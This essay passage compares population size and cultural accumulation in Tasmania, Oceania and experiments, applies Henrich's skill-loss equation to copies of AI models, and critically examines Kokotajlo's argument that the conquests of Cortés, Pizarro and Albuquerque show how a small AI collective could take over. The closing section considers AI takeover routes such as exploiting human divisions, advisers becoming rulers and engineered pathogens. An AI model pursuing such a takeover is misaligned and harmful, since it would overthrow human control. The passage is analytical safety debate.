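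Moltbook also tests only one way of sharing knowledge, through messages. A message is useless unless another agent reads it, takes it seriously and remembers it, and on Moltbook each of these steps often failed. Hinton's copies share knowledge by averaging their weights, which requires none of these steps, so these failures are not evidence against his argument.

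## Tasmania and the separated continents

People in large linked populations seem to have gained a great deal from their links to one another, unlike Moltbook's agents, which gained little. The main evidence comes from landmasses that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age, around 12,000 years ago. Their inhabitants began with similar tools and then had almost no contact for some ten thousand years, so we can compare them to see roughly how population size affects technology. The separation also met the condition of exclusion, because people in Tasmania could not learn what people in China had invented.

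### Four regions in order of size

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) made this comparison in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumes that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population, and that everyone in a region can use any invention made there. A region with more people therefore produces more inventions. Better technology then feeds a larger population, which produces still more. Regions with more land start with more people, so their technology should advance faster.

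By 1500, the regions ranked in technology by size, as Kremer expected. The Old World had the most land and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the farms, cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, as did Tasmanians, who had fewer kinds of tools. If technology had nothing to do with size, the four regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order. Kremer also considers Flinders Island, near Tasmania, whose population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Adding the island lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

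These odds make coincidence unlikely, but they don't show that population was the cause, because larger landmasses differ in other ways too. Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia had far more plants and animals that people could domesticate. Those species alone could have given it more people and better technology, even if the number of inventors made no difference. Five cases aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

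Kremer also tried to predict how densely people would live in each region. On his assumptions, density after $t$ years is

$$d(t)=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{d_0}-k\,t\,T},$$

where $d_0$ is the density at the start, $T$ is the region's land area, and $k$ combines how inventive people are with how much better technology raises the population. He gave every region the same starting density, about 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose $k$ to give the right answer for the Old World.

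| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500, estimated | People per km², predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by choice of $k$) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are close, but the one for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate. A value of $k$ just 1% lower would also cut the predicted density of the Old World from 4.85 to about 1.9. Kremer acknowledges this sensitivity, and that his model needs a higher $k$ than he found from the growth of world population. The ranking is therefore better evidence than the densities.

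Kremer's work on world population also provides estimates of $\lambda$, the exponent in Jones's equation that reflects how much researchers get in each other's way. Kremer warns against relying too much on his estimates, which put $\lambda$ at about 1 or higher, well above the estimates from patents. Both sets of estimates could be right, because a population that grows over thousands of years also spreads out over new places and new problems, while a company that doubles its research staff mostly puts more people on the problems it already has.

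### What Tasmanians made, and what they stopped making

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when land joined the two. The sea covered the route between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the strait is now about 200 kilometres wide. The islanders mined and distributed ochre, wove baskets, built bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and strung necklaces of pierced shells. Stone from a quarry near the west coast reached camps 80 kilometres away. The islanders passed on much of their knowledge, including stories of how the world was made, through song and dance.

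Popular accounts, such as Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, describe the abrupt destruction of this society. British colonists settled the island from 1803, and within a few decades violence, disease and exile had killed most of its people. But Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, and their descendants live there today.

The case that the Tasmanians' ancestors lost techniques comes mostly from excavations by the archaeologist Rhys Jones, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich summarises the evidence in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago the bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones became rarer from about 5,000 years ago and vanished by 3,800 years ago, although fish had probably supplied about a fifth of the meat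 that people ate. Early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted when offered fish. People had probably used some of the bone tools to sew warm clothes. At European contact, Tasmanians wore loose wallaby skins and protected themselves from the cold with grease and ochre.

Henrich counts about 24 kinds of tool in the Tasmanian kit at contact, whereas mainlanders had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of net. Tasmanians did not necessarily lose all the tools missing from their kit. They may never have had some of them, and mainlanders may have invented others after the sea rose. Kremer also lists fire-making among the missing techniques, but a later investigation by the researcher Beth Gott cast serious doubt on that claim. Not every change was a loss, since Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer, and people probably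 invented a new kind of boat about 4,000 years ago.

### Why a small population might lose skills

Henrich explains the losses with a model of how people learn. In each generation, $N$ people learn a skill such as making nets, and all of them try to copy the best net-maker of the generation before. Most do worse than she did, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation tries to copy the best of those. The skill improves if the best learner gains more than the typical learner loses.

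In Henrich's model, a learner's most likely skill is $\alpha$ below that of the person she copies, and $\beta$ measures how widely results vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. Its average is $0.577\beta$ above its most likely value. Calculating the change in average skill from one generation to the next then takes three steps.

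1. Let $a$ be the most likely skill in the present generation, so that the average is $a + 0.577\beta$. The chance that one person's skill is below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-(x-a)/\beta})$. The chance that all $N$ people are below $x$ is this number to the power $N$, which describes the same curve moved up by $\beta\ln N$. The best person is therefore expected to be $\beta\ln N$ above the average.
2. Learners who copy her end up, on average, $\alpha - 0.577\beta$ below her.
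3. The average skill $\bar{z}$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \beta\ln N - (\alpha - 0.577\beta) = -\alpha+\beta(0.577+\ln N).$$

The skill declines if $N$ is smaller than

$$N^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-0.577}.$$

A high ratio $\alpha/\beta$ means a skill is hard to copy and learners' results vary little. The last column of the table assumes that one person in four learns the skill.

| $\alpha/\beta$ | Learners needed | Total population needed |
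|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 330 |
| 7 | 620 | 2,500 |
| 8 | 1,700 | 6,700 |
| 9 | 4,550 | 18,200 |
| 10 | 12,400 | 49,500 |

For a skill with a ratio of 9, the threshold is 4,550 learners. Jones estimated that Tasmania had 4,000 people at contact, but men and women did different work and children had yet to learn it, so Henrich puts $N$ at about 1,000, or 800 without older people who seldom took up new practices. Both figures are less than a quarter of the threshold.

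Other estimates of the population differ a lot. Kremer gives a range of 1,200 to 5,000, while Colin Pardoe has suggested that even 4,000 may be too low, because a very small isolated population should have drifted further from mainlanders genetically than the Tasmanians did. If a quarter of the people learned each skill, Kremer's range gives 300 to 1,250 learners. The smaller group could sustain skills with ratios up to 6.3, and the larger group up to 7.7. Because this limit depends on the logarithm of the number of learners, a fourfold difference in population makes only a small difference to how hard a skill can be to copy and still be sustained.

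The ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ is a bigger problem. Henrich had no measurements of either for any Tasmanian skill, and hoped that archaeologists would obtain some by experiment. Without them, we can explain almost any single loss by choosing a suitable ratio. We can, however, test the order of losses, since the hardest skills should disappear first while easy ones survive or improve. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the number of learners falls from 5,000 to 1,000. A skill with an $\alpha$ of 8 goes from a gain of 1.1 per generation to a loss of 0.5. One with an $\alpha$ of 5 keeps improving, but by 2.5 instead of 4.1. This would explain why stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared, if the bone tools were harder to make.

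### Whom learners copy

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that nobody in a scattered population can find and copy the most skilled person on the island. Henrich (2006) replied in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* that his conclusion is stronger without the assumption that they can, because learners who can reach only the most skilled person nearby have fewer people to choose from, and skills decline more easily. His explanation does require that Tasmanian groups learned from one another, and he points out that hunting with dogs spread rapidly across the island after Europeans arrived.

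Children in small societies also learn a great deal from their parents. If only a proportion $p$ copies the best person and everyone else copies a parent, Henrich finds that

$$\Delta\bar{z}=p\,[-\alpha+\beta(0.577+\ln N)].$$

Skills change more slowly, but the threshold is the same. However, this equation gives no change when everyone copies a parent, which is possible only if children match their parents' skill on average. If those children lost as much as other learners do, and the spread of skill stayed the same, the change would be about $-\alpha+\beta(0.577+p\ln N)$. With half the learners copying parents, a skill with a ratio of 9 would then need about 21 million learners instead of 4,550, so no hunter-gatherer society could keep it. Population size would still matter, but we shouldn't take any particular threshold literally.

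Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made a broader attack in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. In simulations, they found no link between population size and skill when learners copied only their parents or only the most common behaviour. When learners copied people at random, they found a link over a limited range of population sizes. They cite studies of small societies in which parents are the main teachers. They also doubt that a population with declining skill must switch to something simpler. If a group that caught 100 fish a day with nets now catches 90, it might practise more, eat more of something else, or accept the smaller catch.

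Henrich and eight co-authors replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that people rarely follow just one rule. Children begin by copying their parents and later copy someone more successful, as Aka foragers in Central Africa do when they learn from great hunters. This is convincing, because the effect needs only some learners to seek out skilled people, and it would be surprising if none did. But it is a weaker reply to the point about fish, because whether a group gives up its nets depends on what else it can do, which Henrich's equation leaves out.

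### Lost skills or changed habits

The most damaging objection is that Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, which is the opposite of what Henrich's model leads us to expect. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. To make one, someone had only to break a long bone and rub the broken end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept baskets, canoes and long ceremonial songs, which are all harder to learn.

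Henrich could answer that the points mattered because of what people did with them. If people used them to sew fitted clothes, the disappearance of a simple tool may mark the end of a difficult craft. But it could equally mean that people chose to stop making such clothes. Some archaeologists favor this kind of explanation. One has suggested that grease and ochre gave better protection as the climate changed, and another that fishing was not worth the effort where there were seals and seabirds to catch. A third, Everett Bassett, doubts that Tasmanians fished at all, and thinks the fish bones may come from the stomachs of seals they butchered. Henrich notes that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, which counts against Bassett's idea, but says that his own argument does not depend on fishing.

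His best reply to the claim that Tasmanians adapted is to compare them with the Ona and Yahgan peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar climate. The Ona and Yahgan hunted seals as Tasmanians did, but they also fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed capes and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. They used grease along with clothes rather than in place of them. They were at least twice as numerous as Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

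The comparison shows that a cold coast does not force people to give up fishing or warm clothes, but not that Tasmanians were worse off without them. People in similar places can settle on different ways of living and see no reason to change. To tell a lost skill from an abandoned one, we would need to know whether Tasmanians tried to make fishing gear or warm clothes and failed, which the archaeological record can hardly show.

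Chance could also explain the loss of tools. If only a handful of people make barbed spears, they may all happen to die without apprentices. Henrich replies that people would eventually reinvent a useful tool lost this way, whereas bone tools stayed absent for over 3,000 years.

The dispute remains unsettled. Henrich and colleagues deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and wrote that "little hinges on this single example". Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) answered in *Reply to Henrich et al* that they had never rejected the relevance of population size outright, only its use by archaeologists to explain the past. Read returned to the dispute in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, arguing that such models contradict the data on hunter-gatherers. I would not rely much on the Tasmanian case, because one simple tool certainly disappeared there but the reasons are unknown.

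### Islands, patents and laboratories

Better evidence comes from comparing many societies. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied ten groups of fishers and farmers around the time of early European contact. Islands with smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools for getting food from the sea. Islands suit the question because an ocean makes it clearer who could learn from whom.

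Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause. Only two, Kline and Boyd's study and a study of 45 food-producing societies, supported an effect of population. In four of the others, toolkits varied only with how risky the environment was. Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies counted only the people in each group, even though the groups were in close contact with their neighbours. The relevant population is everyone who shares knowledge, which may be far larger than one group. The criticism is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test in most of the world, because nobody knows how many people shared knowledge.

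Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who can learn from whom. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of players make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. Players could see how others had built their tools and how well those tools worked. In larger groups, designs deteriorated less and improved more often, and players were more likely to keep both kinds of tool. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had people pass image-editing and knot-tying skills down a chain. People who could learn from several predecessors became better at editing images, and kept more of their knot-tying skill, than people who had only one.

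These results support the mechanism in Henrich's model, at least when learners can see whose work is best. They provide less evidence about how strong that mechanism is over thousands of years, in societies where a bad season can make a good hunter look like a poor one.

In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), Muthukrishna and Henrich describe a linked population as a collective brain, in which new ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of old ideas. They argue that the rate of innovation depends on how connected people are, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much they differ. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) cites a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940, which found that counties with more people produced more patents per person. The effect was stronger where residents had more varied surnames, a sign of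 varied backgrounds. Inventive people also move to large towns, which could produce the same pattern. The researchers checked for this using immigrants' arrivals, which depended partly on famines abroad and on where companies happened to lay railway tracks.

As with teams of agents, however, more connection is not always better. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd asked players to develop a remedy by combining ingredients. The best remedies combined discoveries from two lines of development. When everyone could see everyone else's results, players tended to copy the same early success and neglect the other line. Groups whose members had only occasional contact explored both lines more often and made better remedies.

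Henrich and Muthukrishna suggest that something similar happened to electric cars, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900. They almost vanished after Henry Ford introduced the cheaper Model T in 1908, and engineers then spent decades improving petrol engines. The example is less clear than the experiment, because a less connected America would still have had to wait for better batteries.

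### Henrich's equation with copies as learners

Henrich wrote his equation for people, and neither he nor his critics apply it to AI systems in this dispute. As an exercise, we can replace the net-makers with copies of a model. An operator can duplicate the best copy exactly, so suppose first that $\alpha$ is zero. The change in each round of learning is then

$$\Delta\bar{z}=\beta(0.577+\ln N).$$

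This is positive for any number of copies as long as $\beta$ is above zero, so even a small collective keeps what it has learned.

But Henrich points out that perfect replication makes $\beta$ zero too, so the skill never changes. A million copies that all do the same thing would preserve a technique without improving it. Any improvement has to come from what the copies try after they are made, and copies of one model tend to try similar things.

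Numbers also help less than one might expect.

| Copies | Gain per round, in units of $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 30,000 | 10.9 |
| 1 million | 14.4 |
| 300 million | 20.1 |

A collective of Karnofsky's size, 300,000 times as large as the pool of learners in Tasmania, would gain only 2.7 times as much per round as a thousand copies would. The length of a round matters far more. A human generation takes about 25 years. Copies that needed a day per round would complete over 9,000 in that time, at least in fields such as programming where tests are quick.

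Setting $\alpha$ to zero is also too generous, because most experiments make things worse. Exact copying also lets the collective discard every failure and keep the original. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 9 for each experiment, about one attempt in 8,100 beats the best version so far. A collective of 810 copies would wait about ten rounds for an improvement but lose nothing in the meantime, whereas a human population with 810 learners and the same odds would lose the skill while it waited. The collective does need a reliable test of which version is best, which the simulated mathematics conference lacked.

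The exercise gives no reason to think that people would lose skills as the Tasmanians did in Henrich's account. A collective that learned faster would not reduce the number of people who learn from one another, and people who could read its results would have more to learn from. Human skills could still decline if AI systems did so much of the work that few people learned to do it. With a ratio of 8, a craft would be at risk once it had fewer than about 1,700 learners, although books and recordings, which the Tasmanians did not have, would make it easier to pass on.

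## Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Columbus reached the Caribbean in 1492, ending the separation of the continents. Within half a century, small Spanish expeditions had overthrown the two largest states in the Americas, and the Portuguese had seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) treats these conquests as evidence about AI. He was responding to the view, which he attributes to Christiano among others, that taking over the world requires more power than the rest of the world combined.

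The conquerors began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources. They knew little about the places they attacked, and they fought among themselves. Kokotajlo thinks they won because their technology and strategy were better, but not very much better. An AI might therefore be able to take over with better software for drones, missile defence, cyberattacks and propaganda, without "god-like" technology such as swarms of self-replicating nanobots.

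Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and had not looked into the cases in detail. He worked from Wikipedia, and some of his details are wrong in ways that affect the argument.

### The three campaigns

Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake. On the way there Cortés fought the Tlaxcalans, whose state the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered, and after a few weeks they became his allies. Several thousand Tlaxcalans were with him when he first entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519. Kokotajlo dates the alliance too late, placing it after the Spaniards' later retreat from the capital.

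According to Cortés, he soon took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. In the spring of 1520 he left for the coast to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died in the fighting, and on the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled, losing hundreds of men. Smallpox reached the city that autumn. Cortés came back with more allies and 13 small warships built for the lake, began a siege in May 1521, and took the city on 13 August. He had about 900 Spaniards by then. Estimates of his Indigenous allies range from 50,000 to 200,000, so Spaniards made up less than 2% of the army.

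Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. An epidemic had killed the emperor a few years earlier, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro in Cajamarca and came with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards ambushed them, killed perhaps 2,000 or more without losing a man, and captured Atahualpa. They collected a huge ransom, executed him anyway, and entered the capital, Cuzco, with help from supporters of his defeated brother. Manco Inca, whom they installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and a smaller Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

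Afonso de Albuquerque governed Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515. He captured Goa in 1510, lost it within months and took it again. In 1511 he captured Malacca, a rich trading city in what is now Malaysia, with just over a thousand men. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque completed his plan to control the Indian Ocean's trade by 1513. But the plan required closing the Red Sea, and his attack on Aden, near its mouth, failed that year, so spices continued to reach Egypt. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave in June 2020, Kokotajlo also credits the campaign with defeating the Ottoman Empire in several naval battles. But Albuquerque's predecessor won the most important victory, at Diu in 1509, against a fleet from Egypt and its Indian allies. The Ottomans did not conquer Egypt until 1517, after Albuquerque's death.

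### How large the technological lead was

Kokotajlo's argument depends on the conquerors' lead in technology having been modest. To show that weapons alone could not have won Mexico, he imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it, and leaving. He doubts that they would have conquered the country, even though they would have known it far better than Cortés did. This is plausible, but it is a guess about something that never happened, and a different guess would reverse the conclusion.

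He later read William Prescott's long 1840s histories of the two conquests. He wrote down his expectations beforehand and reported the results in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. Afterwards, he ranked the Spaniards' horses first in importance, then steel armour, steel weapons and guns. Handguns mattered little, and cannon were useful mainly for knocking down fortifications. The 13 warships surprised him, and he wondered whether Cortés could have won without them. The Aztecs adapted, but only through painful defeats, and they never made good use of pikes, which he thinks were their best chance of stopping cavalry.

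The military historian Bret Devereaux puts Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of Old World farming societies. The decisive advantages, such as horses, metal weapons and dense, disciplined formations, were so old that a Roman legion would have had many of them if it could have crossed the Atlantic. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Diamond likewise lists steel weapons, armour and horses among the immediate causes of Pizarro's success at Cajamarca, along with disease, ships, political organisation and writing.

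The fighting supports both descriptions, because the Spaniards' lead was very large on some ground and small on other ground, which makes it hard to summarise as "modest". In the square at Cajamarca, horsemen with steel swords could kill thousands of people and suffer no deaths. On the narrow causeways out of Tenochtitlan, where horses were of little use, the Aztecs killed hundreds of Spaniards in one night. When an audience member at his talk suggested that armour made the Spaniards almost invulnerable, Kokotajlo replied that many of them gave up their metal armour for Aztec quilted cotton, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Spaniards also came close to annihilation several times.

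Albuquerque is a better example of a modest lead, because his opponents had gunpowder and sometimes more cannon than he did. The economic historian Philip Hoffman argues in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that European rulers steadily improved their gunpowder weapons because they fought one another almost constantly and copied whatever worked. Armed ships and fortresses let small numbers of Europeans hold distant ports. Few local ships could withstand Portuguese guns, so the Portuguese could make merchants buy passes for safe travel at sea.

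The political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes how much this lead achieved. His *Empires of the Weak* (2019) points out that the conquerors of the Americas were small bands of adventurers who did not fight like European armies. In Asia, the Portuguese survived largely because the great land empires cared little about the sea, and the Portuguese were careful not to provoke those empires on land. Chinese fleets drove the Portuguese off in 1521 and 1522. In 1578 a Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese army and killed the king who led it.

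Sharman's point is a problem for the argument from history because the features Kokotajlo needs do not occur together. Albuquerque had a modest lead in technology and took ports, while Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires, had a much larger lead in weapons and help that Albuquerque lacked.

### Disease

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, responded to the essay by arguing that this help was mostly disease. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox, measles and influenza, while people in the Americas had none. Barnett cited estimates that Old World diseases eventually killed 90 to 95% of the native population, and that smallpox killed 60 to 90% of the Incas within a few years. Smallpox also caused the Inca civil war by killing the emperor and his heir. Barnett also cited Africa as evidence, because many societies there had immunity but technology no better than the Aztecs'. Europeans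 did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria.

Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Albuquerque. He also argued that the conquests would be remarkable even if disease had killed 90% of the population. A small force that seemed able to defeat a society 10,000 times its size could still, after adjusting for those deaths, defeat one 1,000 times its size. Barnett replied that losing 90% of its people leaves a society with less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command breaks down, its fields go untended, and it may hardly be able to act as a society at all.

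This was their main disagreement, and there is evidence on both sides. Kokotajlo noted that disease had probably killed closer to half the population than 90% by the time of the conquests, since later epidemics did much of the damage. The Black Death killed a comparable share of Europeans, and he predicted that historians would find few cases in which small bands of outsiders took over European kingdoms afterwards. But the comparison is a weak test, because Europe had no outsiders at its borders with both unfamiliar weapons and immunity to plague. He also argued that if disease kept Europeans out of Africa, Africa is not a case in which a lead in technology and experience failed.

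He nevertheless conceded part of the objection and qualified his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." After reading three long histories, he withdrew the qualification and said his original claims had been correct.

He had predicted with 80% confidence that he would end up giving Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and he ended up thinking the chance might be above 50%. Some of his reasons come from Prescott's account. In it, the epidemic also struck Tlaxcala, where it killed several leaders, and the Aztec ruler who died of it had a successor who seemed just as competent. Cortés had also ruled Mexico for several months before anybody fell ill.

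Kokotajlo deserves credit for writing his predictions down in advance, but he also judged the results himself, and one reader pointed out that the criteria were vague. Prescott's book was also a poor choice for testing the predictions. Prescott wrote more than a century before historians gave disease a central place, and he relied heavily on the conquerors' own accounts. For example, the historian Matthew Restall argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that Moctezuma kept control of his city for much of the time Cortés supposedly ruled it, and that Cortés invented the early arrest.

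The order of events is better evidence than either man's estimate. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan before the epidemic, and the Spaniards and their allies took the city after it. Other things had also changed, especially the number of allies and the ships on the lake, so this doesn't prove that disease decided the war. But it suggests that the qualification was withdrawn too soon.

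Barnett summarised the dispute for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He suggested that disease might also explain why Portugal took only ports, and that the lesson for AI is about pandemics. An AI that could make a dangerous pathogen might do far more harm than we would expect from its other advantages. But the Spaniards did not design smallpox, whereas an AI's pathogen would be a technology like any other, which somebody would have to make in a laboratory.

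### Allies and civil wars

At the final siege, by Kokotajlo's own figures, the Spaniards led an army of roughly 80,000 to 200,000 against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The two sides were of similar size, so this was not a case of Cortés's 500 men defeating several million people. The surprising part is how the Spaniards came to lead such a large army.

Diplomacy is central to Kokotajlo's explanation in the talk: "Military takeover is a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." An attacker doesn't have to defeat everyone at once. Each victory attracts allies for the next battle, and some rivals join without a fight because they expect the attacker to win.

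A simple calculation shows how powerful this could be. If every success doubles an army of 500, it reaches 100,000 after about eight successes, since

$$\log_2\left(\frac{100{,}000}{500}\right)\approx 7.6.$$

A force that grows in this way doesn't need a weapon that could beat 100,000 people, but it has to succeed at every step. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance of getting through all eight is $0.8^8$, or about 17%. We should then expect around five failures for every success, and a history that records only the successes would make the method look much more reliable than it was.

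The calculation also treats the allies as if they belonged to Cortés. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) argues that the small Spanish forces did not win by themselves. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for generations and used the Spaniards for their own purposes. Spanish commanders looked for such rivalries everywhere and took allies from one conquest to the next. Pedro de Alvarado invaded Guatemala in 1524 with thousands of Nahua soldiers from central Mexico and set two large Maya groups against each other. During Manco's siege of Cuzco, fewer than 1,000 Andean allies fought beside the Spaniards at first and more than 4,000 later, including two of Manco's brothers. Restall thinks the Spaniards would probably have lost without them.

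Restall names disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons as the main causes of the Spanish conquests, and thinks the famous expeditions would probably have failed if any one of the three had been absent. This seems the best reading of the evidence. If it is right, no percentage of the credit can be assigned to technology, because the expeditions needed all three causes to succeed.

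The alliances eventually served Spain more than the allies. The Tlaxcalans kept special privileges, but the Spaniards broke other treaties and slowly came to rule the whole region, collecting the old tribute through local nobles whose languages most Spaniards could not speak. Restall counts the idea that the conquest was complete within a few years as another myth. Kokotajlo replied to a similar point from a reader that what matters is when people lose their last realistic chance to drive the invaders out, even if the worst consequences arrive decades later. That is a reasonable standard for judging a danger, but Manco nearly succeeded at Cuzco, which suggests that the chance lasted longer than the dates of the conquests imply.

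### What the conquerors had learned from one another

Kokotajlo attributes the rest of the conquerors' success to cunning, by which he mostly means experience. Their opponents had never dealt with people like them, but Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands for a quarter of a century before Cortés sailed, and the Portuguese had spent about a hundred years building forts along the African coast.

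The conquistadors most resembled a networked collective in how they shared knowledge. What one expedition learned reached the next by letter, printed book and conversation, and Prescott reports that Pizarro spoke with Cortés in Spain before leaving for Peru. According to Kokotajlo's reading of Prescott, the Incas did not know that the Aztec empire had fallen 11 years earlier. Kokotajlo lists three mistakes they might have avoided had they known: they let Pizarro pass their mountain defences, Atahualpa walked into the square with unarmed men, and his generals obeyed him after his capture while the Spaniards waited for reinforcements.

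Diamond emphasises writing, because published accounts of Mexico told later conquerors what had worked. But Pizarro could not read, and the Aztecs were conquered even though they had a form of writing. Contact seems to have mattered more than writing. Restall describes seizing a ruler as routine Spanish practice from the Caribbean onwards, so Pizarro need not have learned the idea from Cortés.

The Aztecs had better intelligence than Kokotajlo had expected, and received detailed reports on Cortés from the moment he reached their territory. They knew where the Spaniards were, but not how cavalry fought or what the newcomers would do as guests. Manco, who had lived among Spaniards for over two years, did much better. His commanders trapped relief columns in mountain gorges and rolled boulders onto them, and his men learned to use captured horses and swords.

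Experience was not enough for the Spanish either. Hernando de Soto was one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca and became rich from his share of the ransom. In 1539 he took about 600 men and more than 200 horses to Florida, where he used the same methods, including capturing local chiefs. He wandered through what is now the south-eastern United States for three years, found no empire and died of a fever. About half his men reached Mexico. He probably knew as much as Pizarro, but the society he attacked had no single ruler whose capture would give him control of the rest.

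### The expeditions that failed

De Soto's expedition is also relevant to Kokotajlo's reply to the charge that he chose his cases because they succeeded. He writes that the conquistadors did not have a few successes among many failures. When somebody asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that the Americas had no other empires that anyone could have failed to conquer.

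Failures were more common than this, and hunger was only one of the causes.

| Dates | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1510 | Portuguese attack on Calicut, in India | The city's defenders killed the commander and many of his men, and badly wounded Albuquerque |
| 1513 | Albuquerque's attack on Aden | His men's ladders broke under their weight, and they withdrew |
| 1517 | Francisco Hernández de Córdoba in Yucatán | Maya fighters killed about half his men, and he died of his wounds |
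| 1527–1535 | Francisco de Montejo's first attempts to conquer Yucatán | The Spaniards abandoned the peninsula |
| 1528–1536 | Pánfilo de Narváez in Florida | Of some 300 who marched inland, four reached Mexico |
| 1539–1543 | De Soto in south-eastern North America | He died, and the survivors left |
| 1550–1604 | Spanish settlement south of the Biobío river in Chile | The Mapuche killed two governors and destroyed most of the towns |

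Narváez was the commander Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520. He had similar weapons and much more experience of America than Cortés had at the start of his campaign.

The Mapuche are the most instructive case. Pedro de Valdivia, who founded Santiago, tried to extend Spanish rule southward, and in 1553 a Mapuche force killed him. Its leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's captive and groom, and had learned how the Spaniards handled horses and what the Spaniards' weaknesses were. The Mapuche became excellent cavalry themselves. In 1598 they killed a second governor, and most of their territory stayed independent until Chile's army occupied it in the late nineteenth century. They too suffered epidemics, but they had no capital or emperor for the Spaniards to capture, and they kept fighting long enough to learn from the war.

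The Spaniards attacked two empires and won both times. Kokotajlo is right that this was no coincidence, but the reason may have more to do with how empires work than with the Spaniards. An empire has a ruler whom officials are used to obeying, a tribute system that an invader can take over, and resentful subjects who will help bring it down. The fragmented Maya were harder to defeat, and their last independent kingdom fell only in 1697. The record suggests that a small force can sometimes take over a large centralised society when rival groups will help it, but usually cannot take over a scattered one.

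### From conquistadors to copies

The cases show that an attacker need not start out stronger than everyone else combined. This weakens Christiano's argument from productivity. His 10,000-fold jump is what a project would need to outproduce all its rivals, but Cortés never had to outproduce Mexico. Kokotajlo therefore imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. An AI collective that wanted human allies could find many divisions among humans to exploit.

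He also expects AI systems to be able to conquer the world while competing with one another, because the conquistadors fought among themselves and still succeeded. Pizarro's men fought a civil war during the conquest, and one faction eventually murdered him. But the Spaniards remained subjects of one king, wanted the same kind of wealth, and rarely put an Indigenous ruler's interests above Spain's. If different companies and governments each trained their own AI systems to be loyal to them, those systems might have no such common allegiance.

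Unlike the conquistadors, an AI collective would get any advantage in experience from its training data. Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, but a language model has learned from much of what people have written about themselves, including their wars and negotiations. Kokotajlo concedes that no AI would have practice in taking over the world, and suggests that greater intelligence might make up for it. The conquistadors' success is not evidence for this, because they are not thought to have been more intelligent than the people they conquered. Modern societies are also much better connected than the Aztecs and Incas were, so if an AI collective attacked one country, people in others would hear about it within minutes.

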